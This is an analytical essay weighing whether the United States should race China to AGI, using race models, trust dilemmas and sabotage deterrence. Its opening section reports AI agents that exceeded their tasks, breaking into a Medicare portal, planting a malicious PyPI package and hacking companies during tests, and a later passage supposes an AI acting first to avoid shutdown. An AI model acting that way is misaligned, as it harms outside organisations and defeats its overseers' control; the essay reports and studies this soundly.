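Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not notify the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, when it wrote to an email address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI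 sent the email.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). But nobody had asked the agent to break into anything, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice the breach. The Australian government ordered an urgent review and will use the findings in its planned AI legislation (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

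Anthropic's incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. The company later found a fourth case, from January. Each time, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

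In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it believed the internet was simulated. Anthropic changed its view after rerunning the model from midway points in the incident with stronger hints that the target was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

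In its later assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and described it as biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment this severe.

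There were other cases. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. The same month, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported a similar incident. In September, the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. OpenAI's models had also escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, an AI company.

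These incidents don't show that American developers are more careless than Chinese ones. American companies looked for such incidents and published many of them, though OpenAI was slow to tell Australia. Anthropic, for example, searched about 481 million transcripts. A Chinese company might have had similar incidents and missed them or kept quiet.

The comparison is also difficult because the evidence on each country covers a different risk. The Chinese figures mostly show how easily people can misuse a model, while the American incidents show models causing harm that nobody asked for, which is closer to loss of control. Little evidence so far supports the theory that training models to censor themselves teaches them to deceive. In one comparison of open models, Zhipu's GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, 14.5%, while OpenAI's two open models had rates of about 47% and 59%.

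The United States is clearly ahead of China on preventing misuse, but the two countries are close to even on keeping AI systems under control. America has the advantage of a larger community of safety researchers, but its best-regarded laboratories failed to keep their own agents out of other people's computers.

### Rule at home

Dictators have always needed people to watch, arrest and sometimes shoot others, and some refuse to do it. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit. In Xinjiang, where most of China's Uyghurs live, the security services have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications into a system of repression that human officers alone could not run. Better AI would make this system cheaper to run and harder to escape.

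Chinese models are already censored. Researchers who audited DeepSeek found that politically sensitive material often appeared in the model's internal reasoning but was omitted or reworded in its final answers. If most people get their information from AI, a government that controls the answers can hide a great deal without banning newspapers.

Some people think AGI could make the Chinese Communist Party less repressive, since rulers nobody can overthrow have less to fear from a protest or a critical article. That is possible, but authoritarian governments have rarely allowed more freedom just because their power was secure. Freedom that depends on posing no threat to the government is also worth much less than ordinary freedom.

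A better argument for China is that its government might share the wealth from AGI more equally. One person who replied to Tomás B. expected this because American workers' wages have stagnated while the very rich have gained. Wagner doubted it. Xi Jinping has campaigned against inequality, but he also opposes what he calls "welfarism", and in recessions his government has preferred investing in industry to giving households money. Wagner also thought that American politics might change quickly if AGI put many voters out of work. Neither country has a plan for distributing this wealth that justifies much confidence.

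The United States has a much better record on repression than China, but that record still has serious flaws. The National Security Agency secretly collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years. The United States also imprisons people at about five times China's official rate, which excludes many kinds of detention, including the camps in Xinjiang. The administration's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, partly over domestic surveillance, is a reason to doubt that officials will always restrain themselves.

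Anthropic's point about enforcers also applies to the United States. Aschenbrenner lists generals who refuse illegal orders as one check on an American president, but a president with an obedient AGI would need fewer generals, and a small group might use such an AGI to seize power. American courts and elections are a large advantage at the start, but how long that advantage lasts depends on who governs and whom the AGI obeys.

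Chinese repression is also a weaker reason to race if an American win would not prevent it. If the United States gets AGI in 2028 and China gets it in 2029, the Chinese government can still use it to entrench its rule, a year later. An American win protects people in China only if Washington uses its lead to keep AGI from Beijing permanently, to bargain for their rights, or to overthrow their government. Few advocates of racing openly propose overthrowing the government. Unless they expect one of the three, they should count most of the harm to China's 1.4 billion people in both outcomes, which narrows the gap between *U* and *C*.

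### Treatment of other countries

For people outside both countries, the main question is what the winner would do to them. A government can be brutal at home but not aggressive abroad, or the reverse.

China has fought fewer foreign wars than the United States. The People's Republic fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, then had border wars with India in 1962, the Soviet Union in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979, and has not fought a major war since. In the same period the United States fought in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, all far from its own territory, and helped to overthrow governments in several countries, including Iran and Guatemala. It has more than 700 military bases abroad, while China has one acknowledged base, in Djibouti.

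China's neighbours see this differently. Beijing claims Taiwan and refuses to rule out taking it by force. Its coast guard harasses Philippine ships in the South China Sea. Beijing crushed Hong Kong's democracy movement despite promising Britain in a treaty to preserve the city's freedoms. In 2020, it restricted imports from Australia after its government called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid.

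Espionage is another form of coercion, and China already uses AI for it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude in an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. So a state can use the best model against other countries without having built it, at least until the developer notices. American intelligence agencies also spy on foreign governments, including friendly ones.

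China's restraint since 1979 may be weak evidence of what it would do with AGI, because for most of that time it could not have fought a large war far from home. The United States might have seemed a peaceful country with a small army in 1895, three years before it took the Philippines from Spain. But if power makes countries aggressive, it could make the United States aggressive too, since with AGI it would have more power than it has ever had. American restraint during the nuclear monopoly is only mildly reassuring, because that lead was hard to use.

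American conduct also varies more from one leader to the next than China's does. After 1945, the United States helped rebuild Western Europe and formed alliances that many countries joined willingly. Under Trump, it has demanded Greenland from Denmark, an ally, and imposed sanctions on International Criminal Court officials. A Dane who felt safe under American leadership in 2015 may reasonably feel less safe now. By contrast, every Chinese leader since Mao has maintained the claim to Taiwan.

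Surveys suggest that foreigners don't much trust either the United States or China. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 37% trusted the United States, 27% trusted China, and 53% trusted the European Union, which has no laboratory likely to reach AGI first. Gallup has found that more people worldwide disapprove than approve of each country's leadership.

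Pew asked about regulation, and people's views of today's governments are a weak guide to how they would feel about a government that had AGI. Still, 37% is well short of a majority, and a ten-point gap is much smaller than policymakers in Washington usually assume. On this count, whether an American win would be better depends on who governs the United States and on where one lives. It would be much better for Taiwan, but for much of Africa or Latin America either country's win could be better.

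### Correcting mistakes

Any government that gets AGI first will make mistakes with it, so it matters whether anyone can find them and force a change. In his reply to Tomás B., Grunewald argued that the United States has the advantage here. He expected China to reveal less about near-disasters and reckless decisions, citing its suppression of information about Covid's origins. America's courts, voters and free press could also put pressure on a government project, or on anyone who tried to use early AGI to concentrate power. Another commenter objected that top laboratories are equally opaque in both countries.

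The American phone records programme shows how such correction works and how long it can take. The public learned the details in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked them. Two years later, after the programme had run for over a decade, a federal appeals court ruled it unlawful and Congress ended the bulk collection. The correction needed a leaker willing to break the law, newspapers willing to publish and judges willing to rule against the government.

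China's government can also reverse its policies. It abandoned its harsh Covid lockdowns in December 2022, within weeks of street protests in several cities. But it kept the one-child policy for about 35 years, and nobody could vote out the officials responsible. When party leaders are convinced they are right, the public has few ways to make them reconsider.

This matters even more over the long run. Moral views on subjects such as slavery and women's rights have changed enormously in the last few centuries, and people will probably come to think some of today's views are wrong too. A society where people can argue in public has a better chance of finding out which ones are wrong. If AGI let one party make its doctrine permanent, the loss could be very large even if the people it ruled lived in comfort.

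America's greatest advantage over China is its ability to correct its government, but AGI could weaken that ability. Elections restrain governments partly because governments need people to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that could get all of that from machines would depend much less on its citizens' consent. It could also watch journalists and possible leakers far more closely than the security services watched Snowden. Even if the laws stayed the same, fewer people might be able to enforce them.

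The comparison also depends on when AGI arrives. Wagner thought that the United States would have a couple of chances to change direction before anyone settled civilisation's long-term future, whereas China might have none. On Anthropic's timetable, the United States may have fewer. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so if transformative AI arrives in 2028, his administration will make the first decisions about it, and voters will have one presidential election soon afterwards. Xi has no term limit. Someone who trusts that the American election would be free and that its loser would hand over power has good reason to put *C* well below *U*, while someone who doubts this should put the two closer together and accept less risk to beat China.

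## Why a race may leave both powers worse off

In a real race, the risk of losing control, *c*, depends on what the competitors do, because each can give up some safety to go faster. The formula for the expected value of a race left this out by treating *c* as a fixed number. The fourth premise of the outrace argument, that speeding up is worth the added risk, therefore depends partly on how rivals respond to each other. Game theory, the mathematics of such interactions, offers a way to test it.

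### A race between teams that can cut corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and an upper limit, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

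A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. If *U* is 1 and a catastrophe is 0, enmity is 1 − *C*, so someone who thinks a Chinese win would be half as good as an American one has an enmity of 0.5.

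The limit µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that abandons all its precautions gains one point, so when µ is 2, the full range of skill is worth twice as much as complete recklessness. When µ is close to 0, skill hardly matters and every team abandons safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, µ is 2 and enmity is 1. Their choices depend on what they know.

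If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(*en*), capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams. Here that is 2/2 = 1, so both teams take full precautions, the stronger one wins by 0.5 to 0.2, and there is no disaster. A laboratory may not know its own capability even if it knows exactly how many chips and researchers it has, because it may not know how hard AI is to build.

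If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. In the example, each team chooses a safety level of half its capability, which is 0.75 for the stronger team and 0.6 for the weaker one. The stronger team still wins, by 0.75 to 0.6, but with a 25% chance of disaster.

If both teams know everything and enmity is 1, the weaker one values its rival's victory no more than a disaster, so it would be willing to drop all its precautions and score 1.2. To stay ahead, the stronger team can have a safety level of at most 0.3, so it wins with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the winner's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to 1.

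Knowing a rival's position is therefore dangerous when the rival is close but helpful when it is far behind. If the weaker team had a capability of 0.4, the gap would be 1.1 and the leader could take full precautions, whereas a leader that knew only its own capability would still run a 25% risk. The table averages over all the capabilities the teams might have, with µ at 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
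|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

With two teams, the danger of close races outweighs the reassurance of wide gaps. The news from Strasbourg in 1944 was reassuring because it showed that Germany was years behind. An estimate that China is two to seven months behind may have the opposite effect. Extra competitors also make a race much more dangerous, and one between the United States and China would involve several companies on each side.

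These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure µ. The teams in the model also choose only once, so they can't watch each other, react or make an agreement. They all feel the same enmity, the team with the best score always wins, and a team that comes second never goes on to build a dangerous AI of its own.

The extreme results also depend on high enmity. Enmity here means how bad a government considers its rival's victory compared with a disaster, not how much it dislikes the rival. Suppose a government scores its own victory at 1, its rival's at 0 and human extinction at −10. Its enmity on the model's scale is then only 1/11, or about 0.09. If both sides scored the outcomes this way, the leader in the example could take full precautions even with a gap of 0.3, because the weaker team would rather lose than risk extinction.

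#### When luck matters

A later model, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), drops the assumption that the best score always wins and reaches a different result about information. How much a lead improves a state's odds depends on what the paper calls decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 2, a lead of 0.3 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning. At 20, it gives 99.8%. In the model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. This makes sense because, when decisiveness is low, a state gains little by cutting corners to get slightly ahead, but learning that a rival is far behind still reassures it.

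Whether Washington should want both sides to know where they stand depends on the first premise of the outrace argument, that a lead of a few months would bring lasting dominance. If that is true, openness may make a close race more reckless. But a lead in human-level AI seems more likely to bring only a temporary advantage, in which case openness probably helps.

It is also unclear whether widening the American lead makes a race safer. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a lagging state holds back a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the same research found that a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. Chip controls might therefore allow more time for safety work, or they might leave a frightened Beijing more willing to use systems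 it doesn't trust.

### The Manhattan Trap

The race model assumes that the prize is valuable. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant, as advocates of racing believe, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and they assume that governments are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. They argue that these assumptions also imply a high risk of war, loss of control and dictatorship.

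If superintelligence could defeat any army and cancel out a nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeded, even at some risk of war. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this:

- China might not have realised what superintelligence could do. But then the United States would have no need to race.
- The project might stay secret. But its data centres, electricity use and supply chains would be very hard to hide.
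- China might expect to win. But that requires a close race, which leaves no spare time for safety.

Spying creates a similar dilemma. The American lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal the results, but Beijing has more reason to use force if they can't.

According to the argument about control, a country could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved very quickly, because rivals would keep up with gradual progress. But rapid improvement would give developers little time to invent new methods of control, and the old methods may fail on a much more capable system. The consequences of failure would also be worse, since a system that could beat every foreign army could presumably beat its own country's.

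Even if a system obeyed perfectly, the few people who commanded it could use it to seize power at home. In a race, they would also have built it quickly and secretly, without public debate about who should control it.

This is a strong reply to someone like Aschenbrenner because it uses his own assumptions and doesn't need an estimate of how hard alignment is. It is much weaker against someone like David Sacks, whose idea of winning doesn't involve a decisive advantage. The argument about war is less secure than the other two. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over software that still looks harmless, though they think this could change if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

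### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. The United States might build a huge data centre because it fears Chinese hackers, and China might see it as preparation for an attack.

AI makes this problem unusually hard. A model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in American software can also find flaws in Chinese software. And because AI capabilities are so hard to measure, each side may form a very different view of who is ahead. Advocates of racing make the problem worse when they announce their aims, since a Chinese planner could reasonably feel threatened by Amodei's phrase "robust military superiority."

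In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race: losing it, starting a war and losing control of AI. They connect the first two to the security dilemma. A race would push armed forces to automate more of their work, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power that feared for its deterrent might even automate the decision to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. The dispute over Taiwan would also become more dangerous, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

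They see a similar dilemma between people and machines. People might want to shut down an AI before it became too powerful, and an AI that expected this might act first, even if both would have preferred to cooperate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these fears could be self-fulfilling. When one country races, it gives its rival a reason to race and makes mutual restraint look hopeless. They saw no true race in 2025, partly because governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. But their argument is stronger against a government crash programme than against commercial development, which would continue in both countries even if their governments trusted each other completely.

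### Why speed adds danger

*Against racing to AGI* describes five routes to catastrophe. A misaligned AGI might take over, or a person might use an aligned one to seize power. A state might start a war to stop a rival's project. Repeated disruption might weaken society until it collapsed. Competition might lead people to hand over decisions to machines until humans no longer controlled anything important.

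Alignment by itself removes only the first of these routes. Suppose, for illustration, that each route independently has a 3% chance of leading to catastrophe. The total risk is then about 14%. If racing doubles each chance, the total rises to about 27%, and solving alignment completely would lower it only to about 22%. The real risks are probably not independent, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that some may work against each other. For instance, an AI that reliably obeys is less likely to take over but more useful to a would-be dictator.

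They also make two arguments about safety research. One uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the most capable AI stays within the range its developers know how to handle. Tests can show when a system is about to leave that range, but they help little if the developer refuses to stop. Racing therefore wastes much of the safety work that is supposed to make it acceptable.

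The other argument is that a race leaves less time. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one arrives. AI assistants might make up for the lost research time, but they can't do much to speed up legislation, treaty negotiations or public debate, and protection against the other four routes depends partly on these.

These arguments make it very likely that speed adds some risk, but they don't show how much.

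### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Even if leaders in both countries accept that a race is dangerous, whether they stop depends on which of two games they are playing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing with payoffs that form a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is each side's best choice, but when both race, both end up worse off than if both had held back. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

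| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

They then change three of the payoffs. A mutual race is more dangerous than its advocates admit, so its value falls from 2 to 1. Racing alone might not bring a decisive advantage, so its value falls from 4 to 3. Mutual restraint allows the two countries to cooperate on safety, so its value rises from 3 to 5. The result is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

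| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is worthless without a way to punish whoever breaks it. Even if the United States were certain that China would hold back, it would race, because its payoff would be 4 from racing and 3 from holding back. In the trust dilemma, it would keep its promise, because its payoff would be 5 from holding back and 3 from racing. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both equilibria, so two countries that both want restraint can still end up racing if they doubt each other.

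The trust needed for restraint depends on the payoffs. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 5*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above one third. Katzke and Futerman use different payoffs, with 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, *q* only has to exceed about 11%, which fits their claim that checks on compliance could be far from perfect.

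A trust dilemma makes cooperation rational but not necessarily easy, because the trust required depends heavily on how bad it would be to hold back while the other side races. If that outcome scores −20 instead of 0, *q* has to be above about 72%. Someone who believes in decisive strategic advantage will probably think a large negative number is right.

#### Where one game becomes the other

Roussel and colleagues use their 15% risk of catastrophe from racing to calculate how harmful a catastrophe must be to change whether states race or pause. For two evenly matched states, with little uncertainty about the technology and a winner that takes everything, their formulas give two thresholds. On a scale where winning safely scores 1 and losing safely scores 0, each state races even if its rival pauses when the harm is below about 1.6, and pauses even if its rival races when the harm is above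 about 8.9. In between, they face a trust dilemma, in which each does best to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races.

Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, since cutting corners is less attractive when it may not bring victory. The figures depend on the 15% estimate, but a government only has to think that extinction is clearly worse than defeat to pass the first threshold.

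Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice, and the harm of a catastrophe is 2. The formulas then imply that the leader should pause whatever its rival does, while the laggard should race because it has little chance of winning otherwise. American restraint would not be enough in this case, and Washington would also have to make losing less frightening for Beijing.

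These states choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and once the leading company's capability exceeds it, a disaster could end both companies' profits. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, racing without restraint is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. At intermediate levels of risk, they might do either.

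Suppose two companies' profits would grow 10 percentage points a year faster if both raced than if both paced themselves. Both would then be better off pacing themselves once the risk of disaster from racing exceeded roughly 10% a year. They might still race above that point, because each may expect the other to. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A government that cared about its citizens' lives as well as profits should be willing to slow down at a lower risk.

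### Why states might race anyway

A shared interest in avoiding catastrophe affects policy only if leaders believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect many of them to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Their disbelief would make a war over it less likely but a loss of control more likely. Both governments would have to be convinced to avoid a race, because if Washington sees a trust dilemma but Beijing sees a prisoner's dilemma, Beijing will race, and Washington's best response in the table above is to race too.

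*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, whereas misalignment is a future one. In its model of an arms race, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses security. The model gets this result by leaving catastrophe out of what states value, so it is a poor guide to what they should do, but it may describe quite accurately how some officials think.

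Roussel and colleagues reply that concern is growing. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and a series of government actions that began in 2023. But Trump later scrapped one of those actions, Biden's executive order, so the public's concern has lasted longer than the government's.

Cheating is a harder problem. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections have to show that a state is complying without exposing its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman, who discuss this research, think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect than most military AI, because it would need enormous data centres that look different from civilian ones.

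That second claim looks doubtful in 2026. Companies train their commercial models in the largest data centres and use those models to help develop their successors, so an inspector could not easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary business. The size of a training run is an imperfect guide too, as Kimi K2 Thinking's small one showed. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient or widely distributed training would make control harder.

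Fudenberg and Koh show that the longer a company can keep a new model private, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, which makes breaking an agreement more attractive. Inspectors would therefore need to see what laboratories have built, including models they have not released.

This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, but the players have different options in the two models. In the older model, teams choose once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut corners. In the newer one, a company that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the threat of that response helps keep both slow. Openness is therefore much more useful as part of an agreement than on its own.

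Finally, a state that expects to win may prefer to gamble. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, because that is the smaller risk.

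Which option is the better gamble depends on both assumptions. If a Chinese win is half as bad as a loss of control, the two options are about equal. If an agreement can cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%, holding back is clearly better, even for a government that thinks a Chinese win is as bad as extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore refuse to say whether a country should race if it is certain its rival will race no matter what, and they deny that anyone is in that position. They are probably right about China's government today, but an American president who disagreed would not be irrational to race.

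Some cooperation makes sense even then. No state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share alignment methods. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment methods is less straightforward, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army.

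## Deterring a rival's project by threat of sabotage

In a trust dilemma, each country holds back only if it expects the other to hold back too. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to get restraint without much trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI. In their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that a country racing to superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

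The paper opposes an AGI Manhattan Project of the kind the U.S.-China commission had recommended four months earlier. China would be permanently inferior if such a project succeeded, and would share in the disaster if the Americans lost control of their AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect China, as a nuclear power, to try to prevent both outcomes.

### How the threat would work

Each side would first have to see what the other was doing. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to the paper's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, most want states to watch for an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. AI that only helps human researchers does not count. They consider a recursion the most likely route to dominance and a plausible route to losing control, since AI systems would be designing their successors with very little human oversight. The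 risk of losing control would give even an ally that trusted Washington's intentions reason to worry.

A state that detected a rival's recursion would respond in steps. It would start with spying, which states already do, then move to covert sabotage of a training run, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. The last step would be hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each step would show that the state was serious and give the rival government a chance to stop.

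A government that expects to lose its data centres before it finishes the project has little to gain by rushing, and would do better to accept limits that both sides can check. Hendrycks and Khoja think that wary states would never agree to a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations, so the threat of sabotage has to come before inspections.

The sabotage would come before the rival's project succeeded, whereas MAD depended on striking back after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare the scheme to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is awkward for their argument because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

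The strategy has two other parts besides deterrence. Non-proliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and building more chips at home.

The parts of the scheme conflict. A country that uses AI to become much stronger may look to its rival as if it is seeking dominance. Barnett and Scher also point out that laboratories would need defences strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to look in and interfere. Aschenbrenner's sealed rooms, if they worked, would defeat the scheme by keeping those governments out. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as lower under threats of sabotage than under an American national project, but the risk of war as equally high.

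### Red lines and warning

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no moment as unmistakable as a missile launch, which early-warning systems can trace to its source. If the United States automates a little more of its research each month, an approach deterrence theorists call salami slicing, China never has an obvious point at which to object.

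The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt frontier AI development. In its *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. A country must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, its rival must be able to monitor the line, and both must understand where it is.

He doubts that full automation of AI research meets any of these conditions. A company that trains a better programming model also gets a better AI researcher, even if it isn't trying to build one. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they often make a model much more capable after its main training. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this from outside the company.

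The line may also come too late for a government to act. Suppose that spies need two months to confirm a recursion and their government needs another month to decide what to do. The government could still act in time if the recursion took a year to produce superintelligence, but not if it took six weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, but Abecassis notes that others consider a much faster recursion plausible. Nobody has observed a recursion, so a government would have to rely on a forecast for its security.

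Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test them. This is a good answer to the demand for precision, but it is less convincing about monitoring. An ambiguous threshold deters people only if they know roughly how close they are to it, and an AI laboratory may not know.

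Abecassis finds a circularity here too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state cannot target its threat well until it knows what its rival is doing, which is what the inspections are for. Ordinary espionage might reveal enough for a first threat. Otherwise, the state would have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which looks much more like blackmail.

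His own solution is to draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which are far easier to detect than a change in how a laboratory does research. But a line that early would forestall advanced AI altogether and delay many of its benefits. That outcome is more acceptable to MIRI than it would be to Washington or Beijing.

### Credibility and lasting damage

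Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to the last good one. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, the best-known successful attack of its kind. The computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. He admits the sample is small.

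Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are more fragile than that. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because they use so much power and give off so much heat, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country could protect itself against these threats, but only by spending time and money it would otherwise put into the race, and Hendrycks and Khoja count even a delay as a success.

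Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, three researchers at RAND, have objected that the prospect of delay would not deter a country, because giving up its project loses it much the same thing as having the project sabotaged. Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to a government, its project costs 5, and giving up is worth 0. Racing is then worthwhile if the project has more than a 5% chance of surviving, so sabotage would have to work at least 95% of the time to deter it.

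Punishment and reassurance can each make the threat stronger. If the saboteur also inflicts a punishment that the government values at −50, racing is worthwhile only when the project's chance of survival is above about 37%. If instead the rival will give up the race when the government does, and the government values that outcome at 40, racing is worthwhile only above 45%. In this example, reassurance deters more than punishment does, with much less danger of starting a war.

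Punishment is dangerous because the victim can retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this kind of ambiguous threat as a success. If it deters Chinese attacks on the American power grid, it may also deter Chinese attacks on American data centres, in which case China's threat of sabotage would not be credible.

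In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025), Oscar Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen, which is high enough for a planner to take seriously but too low to rely on. The figures are one person's judgement, and the steps are not fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight back.

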